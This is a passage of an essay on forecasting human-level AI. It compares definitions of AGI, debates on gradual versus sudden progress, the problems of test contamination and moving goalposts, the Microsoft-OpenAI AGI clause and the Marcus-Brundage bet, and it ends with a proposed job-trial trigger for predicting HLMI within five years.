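Nilsson had told Kruel that no single milestone would do, and twelve researchers, including Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and J. Storrs Hall, reached a similar view in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The paper describes a landscape of human abilities, based largely on how children develop. It places several test scenarios in that landscape, including learning unfamiliar video games, coping with preschool, understanding stories and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Research groups could start in different places and take different routes across it.

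On this view, the best sign that AGI is near would be a single system that does well in most of the landscape. Such broad success is less likely to be a fluke than success on a single test, and the landscape also shows which regions remain. AI has made great progress on games and stories, but no robot can yet reliably make coffee in any kitchen. The landscape doesn't show how long the last regions will take, however, and AI could master preschool a month after it masters making coffee or twenty years after.

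### Many small steps or a few insights

Whether any single event can be decisive depends on how progress happens. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson thinks powerful AI will need a huge stock of tools and knowledge, which many groups will build up in small steps. Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights could make an enormous difference. He points to the human brain, which is much more capable than a chimpanzee's although evolution had little time to redesign it.

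A simple calculation shows why this matters for a trigger. In each of the following three cases, AGI is 15 years away on average.

In the first case, AGI requires 300 small steps, and researchers complete about 20 a year. In the second, it requires exactly three insights, and researchers have a 20% chance each year of finding the next one. In the third, the yearly chance is the same, but nobody knows how many insights are needed, and each new one has a one-in-three chance of being the last. The table shows the chance that AGI arrives within five years.

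| How progress happens | At the start | After 100 steps or one insight | After 200 steps or two insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 small steps | About 0% | About 0% | About 50% |
| Three insights | 6% | 26% | 67% |
| Unknown number of insights | 29% | 29% | 29% |

In the first case, no single step is worth announcing, but the trend is very informative. With 100 steps to go, AGI is five years away, give or take about six months. That estimate is useful only to someone who knows the total is 300, which is why one Oxford respondent wanted a universal measure of intelligence with the human level marked on it.

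In the second case, the second insight makes a fairly good trigger, but it would be hard to name in advance because anyone who could describe it precisely would already have much of it.

The third case is closest to the world Yudkowsky describes. Each discovery is real progress, but nobody knows how many more are needed, so the forecast stays where it was. A reader of his essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the last one.

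Measures such as METR's time horizon have risen fairly steadily for years, which fits progress through small steps better than progress through rare insights. But they cover only tasks that researchers already know how to set and mark, so a steady rise doesn't rule out that human-level AI still needs an insight no one has had.

### Alarm without agreement

Yudkowsky wrote his essay five years before ChatGPT, so we can compare it with how people have reacted to much more capable AI. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company announced such a pause.

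That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, shows that the alarm hasn't faded.

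These events look more like Grace's account than Yudkowsky's. People spoke up one after another, making it easier for others to join them, without any event that everyone accepted as proof. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing such fears until the end. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, kept dismissing them, but the heads of three of Meta's main competitors signed the statement.

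Yudkowsky could reply that AGI may be close. He allowed that shortly before AGI, the signs might become so blatant that people would feel able to say it was ten years away. He also imagined sceptics at that stage objecting that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems can now pass for human in a short conversation and have produced hundreds of mathematics manuscripts, so sceptics now mostly point to other missing abilities.

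Yet people who have seen the same systems still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, even if different definitions account for some of the gap. The public statements don't show agreement on dates either, since a person could sign the sentence about extinction while believing AGI was fifty years away.

The years since 2023 therefore support Yudkowsky's claim about evidence better than his claim about social behaviour. Even after GPT-4, a pass on the short Turing test and research-level mathematics, informed people still disagree by decades about when to expect AGI. They disagree even though it is no longer very embarrassing to say that AGI might be near, so much of the uncertainty seems to be real rather than a fear of looking foolish.

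Disagreement doesn't prove that all the evidence is weak, since Szilard was right about fission while Fermi doubted him. Someone may already have chosen a good milestone for human-level AI. If so, people who know just as much about AI will probably reject it, perhaps until the five years are nearly over.

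## Why do experts not agree on a trigger, and how could one be worded?

Suppose one researcher thinks the Turing test result of March 2025 means human-level AI will follow within five years, and another disagrees. They may mean different things by human-level AI. They may disagree about whether a five-minute chat with an undergraduate was a proper Turing test. Or they may agree on both but have different theories of what a machine needs to pass for a person. Careful wording can resolve the first two disagreements, which are about definitions, but not the third, which is about how intelligence works.

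### Which human-level AI?

Two of Kruel's experts, Uther and Bentley, complained that "human-level" meant little or nothing. Nilsson avoided the problem by using his own "employment test", which he had published in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. Machines pass if they can do the jobs that people are paid to do. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes that Nilsson relaxed the test in the same 2005 article. Machines only have to be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone has automated them, because many jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did.

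In a quotation on the Foresight Institute's website, Nilsson proposes measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. When Kruel asked him for dates, he used 80% as the threshold. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. His threshold therefore requires some robots, which the 2011 definition doesn't, but it allows machines to fail at a fifth of all jobs.

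Even 80% is ambiguous, because it could mean 80% of occupations or 80% of workers. Suppose a country has 100 occupations, and 20 of them, such as nurse and shop assistant, employ 70% of its workers. An AI that could do only the other 80 occupations would pass if the test counts occupations, but it could replace only 30% of workers. Employment also shifts towards work that machines can't do, so if the test counts workers, the same AI could score 80% one year and 60% ten years later.

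Writers disagree about who coined "AGI". Scientific American credits the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997, while *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun's collection of definitions, credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg in 2002. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything imaginable, everything humans can do, or only what is important.

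The date of HLMI could shift by years depending on whether a machine qualifies once it can learn every job or only once it can do every job. The gap would be short if the machine could learn any job in a month, but long if it needed years of practice in each workplace, as a surgeon does.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, reject most existing definitions because those definitions treat humans as general. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, plays far worse than a program that is fairly easy to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that brains are general, since they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They would rather aim for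 a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and can also do important things we can't. Researchers can measure how quickly a system learns a new task, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important and how fast the system must learn them.

Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at UC San Diego, and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* commentary in February 2026 that AGI has already arrived. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises the commentary. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But we credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, and Chen and his colleagues think we now have more evidence of this kind for language models than we ask of any individual person.

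If AGI already exists, anyone who chose GPT-4's reading ability, reached in March 2023, or the Turing test, passed in March 2025, as the milestone was right, unless AGI arrived before that milestone.

Readers of the site raised several objections. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismisses the demand for physical tasks as anthropocentric. Will Conner criticized its treatment of agency. Chen and his colleagues accept that language models don't form goals of their own, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle may well be intelligent, but the 2011 definition requires a machine that can take a person's place, and a company could hardly replace its office manager with something that waits for questions.

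### Is AGI an event at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a more basic objection. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that no particular level of ability marks AGI. They also expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise themselves, as they did with electricity. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and changed world politics almost at once.

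Experts find a flaw in every kind of definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world as much as the system. For example, even the most capable AI can't do a medical researcher's job if society won't let it experiment on people. A definition based on what happens inside the machine is hard to check, and one based on test scores encourages developers to train for the tests.

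Their argument about slow economic effects matters little for the five-year question, because the 2011 definition is about what a machine *can* do. A machine could be capable of nearly everything for years before most companies used it. But they also argue that we can recognise AGI only in retrospect, since no laboratory can reproduce the messy conditions of real work. If so, the five years could end before anyone knows whether HLMI arrived in time.

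One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that AI will cross a threshold with sudden effects when it is as good as its human builders at designing and building language models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, because some abilities may require slow contact with the real world. They admit that they could be wrong and want an early warning system for such self-improvement, but they don't think any definition of AGI would provide one. Their essay is therefore a better argument against AGI as an end point than against looking for milestones. Since they wrote it, AI does seem to have sped up research at Anthropic.

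### Has the machine really passed?

People can accept a milestone in advance and still disagree about whether a machine has reached it. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a revised version of the forum post that cited the bar exam as a bad proxy and Racter's book as a fluke, explains why proxies are surprisingly easy for machines. Examiners like chess and written exams because everything the player or candidate has to deal with is on the board or in the booklet. This makes the results easy to mark but also lets a machine succeed by searching through moves or memorising a vast library. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have to cope with real streets, and progress on them has been slower than people predicted.

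Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has written about AI testing for the OECD, gives a more general reason. Human exams are meant to distinguish one person from another, so they don't test abilities that all people share. A bar exam, for example, doesn't test whether the candidate will remember a client's name next week.

Basing the trigger on real work would create another problem, because people would use AI to finish the tasks it can do and leave only those it can't. The Second Thoughts essay considers asking an AI to fix the issues that users report in open-source software. LangChain, a popular project, had 1,654 open issues at the time. If an AI could fix 60% of them, people would use it to do so, and it would then score zero on the 660 or so that remained. A better AI would soon score zero too. Counting the share of *closed* issues that AI fixed avoids this problem, but it measures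 the combined effect of all the tools in use, with some delay, so it can't show when a particular system reached the milestone.

The essay ends with only two milestones that seem to have no serious flaw: getting top marks in the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. AI systems that solve research-level problems have presumably already passed the Putnam milestone. Doing laundry requires a robot, which HLMI in the 2011 sense does not.

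A fluke like Racter's is easier to guard against. For scientific discoveries, the essay suggests ignoring any result that people would publish only because an AI produced it, and any result from a system built for one purpose, such as AlphaFold. It also suggests waiting for several successes in different fields, since a single one could be luck. OpenAI's recent mathematics manuscripts are numerous enough but come from only one field, so they would not meet this test.

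Another weakness of published tests is that the questions and answers can leak into the text developers use to train their next model. Suppose a model was trained on the answers to 30% of the questions and can solve half of the rest. It will score 65%, but would score only 50% on new questions. If the pass mark is 60%, the model reaches the milestone only on the published test, and even its developer may not know which result to believe. Examiners can prevent this by writing new questions after the developer has finished training. This takes a lot of work for long tasks, since just measuring how long a one-month task takes a person requires a month of someone's time.

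### Moving the goalposts

After a machine passes a test, people often decide that the test was too easy. *Second Thoughts* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require thought and a programmer finds a way to pass it. Everyone can see how the program works, so they conclude that the test never required thought. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, noticed a related habit among critics, who complained that the Turing test had put the field on the wrong track and then asked for even harder tests.

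This is unfair when the critic has no standard that a machine could meet. Engineers will always understand something about how their machine works. If understanding a solution is enough to show that it isn't intelligent, then no machine can be intelligent, and no test of a machine can be a milestone.

But people can also learn something from how a machine passed. MIRI quotes a 1958 article in which Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They added that there might be a trick for playing excellent chess that was as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg and revealed nothing about human thought, though they saw no sign of one. Deep Blue's search was close to such a trick, so people who stopped treating chess as a sign of human-level intelligence after 1997 were relying on an exception that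 Newell and his colleagues had published 39 years earlier.

I. J. Good, who had predicted the intelligence explosion, made no such exception when he wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. That trigger was as clear as any on the Oxford forms, but it was a false alarm. Good could reasonably have changed his mind when he saw how the programs worked, but his prediction would have been more useful if he had said beforehand which methods wouldn't count.

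### Why the same pass means different things

Now suppose that everyone accepts the 2011 definition and agrees that the machine passed fairly. MIRI suggests making Nilsson's test concrete by giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a list. Suppose one system passes the written exams for 50 occupations, and three researchers had each beforehand put the chance of HLMI in the next five years at 20%. The invented numbers below show how far apart their estimates could end up.

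| What the researcher believes | Chance of passing if HLMI follows | Chance of passing if it doesn't | New chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability lies behind most jobs | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Each job needs its own preparation | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Exams have little to do with real work | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The top row is close to MIRI's idea of general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals efficiently in many fields and to transfer learning from one field to another. If you accept this idea, it is hard to see how a system could pass 50 exams without being general.

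Goldfeder and colleagues would probably fall closer to the second row. They expect specialised systems to win, because a system that concentrates its resources on one task will usually beat one that spreads them over many. A developer might get a system through 50 exams by preparing it for each one, and then have to prepare it again for the 51st.

Narayanan is closest to the third. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he tells the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Cotra asks whether better AI might transfer what it learns from areas where data are easy to collect. If it can, this limit matters much less, and the exams become better evidence.

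Alfred Spector, then Google's head of research, thought that knowledge databases, language software and neural networks might become intelligent when combined with feedback from users. For him, even a set of separately developed skills could be a promising sign.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the *Nature* article, wouldn't judge whether a machine is intelligent by its answers alone, because a big enough table of stored questions and answers could pass any typed exam with no intelligence at all. He compares this to looking at an apple in a shop, where a glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. HLMI in the 2011 sense doesn't have to be intelligent in Maudlin's sense, since a table that could do everyone's job would replace them just as well. Knowing how a machine works is still useful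 because it helps us predict where the machine will fail, as a table would on any question it doesn't contain.

The three researchers in the table agree about how likely the system is to pass if HLMI is near. They disagree about how easily it could pass if HLMI is not near, and they can test this. They could pick a 51st occupation at random, give the system the exam for it, and then put the system to work in an actual office. Someone who believes in a general ability should expect it to manage without further preparation. Someone who believes in specialisation should expect it to fail the exam, and someone who shares Narayanan's view should expect it to do worse in the office than in the exam.

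### A contract, a charter and a bet

Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to define AGI well, because billions of dollars depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts from 2019 onwards. The wording of the original contract became public during Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

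| Agreement | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights and access to research |
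| April 2026 | Not mentioned | Nothing that the companies have announced |

Under the old terms, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. Microsoft reportedly worried that the board would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The $100 billion profit test was more concrete, but profit is only a proxy for AGI. A company could earn that much from a very good programming tool that can do nothing else, or build AGI and give it away. The accounting was also open to argument, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the money.

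The expert panel dealt with the conflict of interest. But the terms OpenAI (2025) published did not define AGI or name any panel members. Under those terms, the panel's decision also mattered less than the board's had, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and its rights to confidential research methods would end by 2030 at the latest.

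In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said their contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is dead. He is probably right, but the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research rights, so outsiders can't tell whether anything still depends on a declaration of AGI.

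The companies said they made the change because both wanted more certainty. This suggests that they found it easier to use fixed dates than to define AGI, even with strong incentives and many lawyers. It doesn't prove that nobody can define AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a different kind of trigger. The company promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Hardly any other proposed trigger states a probability. But the condition is itself a forecast, so OpenAI and its rival would first have to agree on how close AGI is, and the charter doesn't specify whose estimate counts. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could also avoid the promise by deciding that the rival wasn't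 safety-conscious enough.

More recently, the company has left definitions until later. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and say they will "define what that means" at that point. A forecaster can't do much with a milestone if its developer will decide what counts as reaching it after seeing the result.

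The most detailed attempt at fair terms is a December 2024 bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his doubts about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

Ordinary adults can more or less do four of the ten tasks: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write accurate short biographies and learn a new video game within hours. Writing legal briefs without inventing cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs both require an expert. The last four tasks are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

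Even if AI can do all six easier tasks, Brundage still needs two of the four hardest. The proofs look promising, given how much AI now does in Lean. He would also need a great book, screenplay or discovery, and the result could easily depend on the judges' taste.

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges together and give them broad discretion. A task can count as achieved even if nobody has tried it with AI, if the judges think it was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The same system doesn't have to do everything unaided, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. After discussions with Davis and another researcher, Marcus and Brundage made the proof task more precise. An AI must now convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.

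Readers still saw room for dispute. One worried about cherry-picking, because a system that often invents cases will sometimes produce a brief with no invented cases. Another noted that 10,000 lines might be the core of an operating system or a fairly simple website. Marcus and Brundage rely on the judges to deal with such problems. When someone asked about a film with an ambiguous ending, the reply was that a great answer might be "hard to say", followed by the considerations on each side.

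Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses the bet, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he loses. In an ordinary bet, these odds would make sense for Brundage only if he were at least 91% sure of winning. But both men have promised to donate their own stakes even if they win, so they are betting on who chooses the charities, and we shouldn't take the 91% too literally. Forecasters, however, favored Marcus. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning, based on forecasts from 54 people.

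The bet tests whether AI will reach a milestone by a certain date, not whether HLMI would follow. But a prominent sceptic and a prominent optimist agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The Oxford respondents and Kruel's experts did not reach that level of agreement.

### A trigger written out in full

A good forecast can be much shorter than the bet and still specify the task, pass mark, deadline, judge and probability. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of forecasts on Substack, gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people at least eight hours, according to METR or another public evaluation. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview met that threshold in May 2026, ten months before the deadline.

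A trigger also needs an end point and a rule for when the five years begin. The following trigger is meant to avoid the problems above.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | One AI system does a new employee's work in ten occupations, for eight weeks each, at ten real employers. |
| Conditions | An independent organisation draws the occupations by lot, once the developer has stopped changing the system. It draws from the occupations on the US government's 2018 list that people can do entirely by computer and telephone. The system gets the same instructions, documents and corrections as a new employee and no help from its developer. It may cost up to ten times an employee's wage. |
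| Pass mark | In each occupation, three experienced workers compare the system's work with a qualified newcomer's, without knowing which is which. The system passes if at least two of them rate its work as equal or better. It must pass in eight of the ten occupations, and then do so again with a new draw. |
| Judge | Five people with no financial interest, named before the first draw. The developer picks two, a well-known sceptic picks two, and those four pick the fifth. They publish their decision and reasons within 90 days of the last trial. |
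| Date rule | The five years start on the last day of the second set of trials. The developer must register every attempt in advance and publish its failures. |
| End point | Under the same rules, one system does as well as the median experienced worker in at least 95 of 100 occupations for a year. This year must begin within the five-year window. |
| Stated probability | 70%, compared with 25% for the same five years before anyone knew the result. |

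The 70% and 25% are only examples. With these numbers, the trials would multiply the odds of HLMI by 7, from 1:3 to 7:3. Anyone who adopts the trigger has to supply both numbers, because 70% would be only a small increase for someone who already gave HLMI a 65% chance.

The second draw makes it harder to pass by luck. A system that can do only half of the occupations on the list has about a 5.5% chance of passing eight out of ten. If its developer makes five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 25%. Requiring two passes in a row cuts the chance to 0.3% per attempt, while a system that can do 90% of the occupations will still pass both draws about 86% of the time.

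Real jobs are a much better guide to real work than exams are, and an employer's private documents are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Drawing the jobs by lot helps with the disagreement about theories. If each job needs its own preparation, a developer would have to prepare for hundreds of them to have a good chance, whereas a system with general ability could start without preparing for any particular job. Critics could still say afterwards that office jobs were easy, but the sceptic's two judges would have approved or rejected the result under rules that everyone had seen.

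Some objections remain. A company that keeps its best system secret may never enter it, so HLMI could arrive without the trigger. A job that AI has already taken over stays on the 2018 list, but it may have no employer or human newcomer left for the comparison. Some employers couldn't legally take part, for instance where the work requires a licence. The end point also omits jobs that someone has to do in person, such as running a school, even though much of a head teacher's work is mental and so falls under the 2011 definition.

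The warning would also come rather late. By the time one system can do a new employee's work in most computer-based jobs, many companies will probably have stopped hiring new employees for those jobs. The second set of trials and the judges' 90 days could delay the official answer by another five months, though only the 90 days would count against the five years.

The stated probability is the hardest part to check. If HLMI doesn't follow, someone who said 70% can reply that this was one of the other 30 cases in 100, and the forecast can't be tested again because the milestone is reached for the first time only once. They could show that they meant 70% by offering a bet at 7 to 3. Someone who accepts every other row of the table but thinks AI takes much longer to acquire experience than competence might write 30% in the last row. The two of them could then argue about the fairly specific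 question of what a system that copes with a new job for eight weeks would still get wrong over a year.
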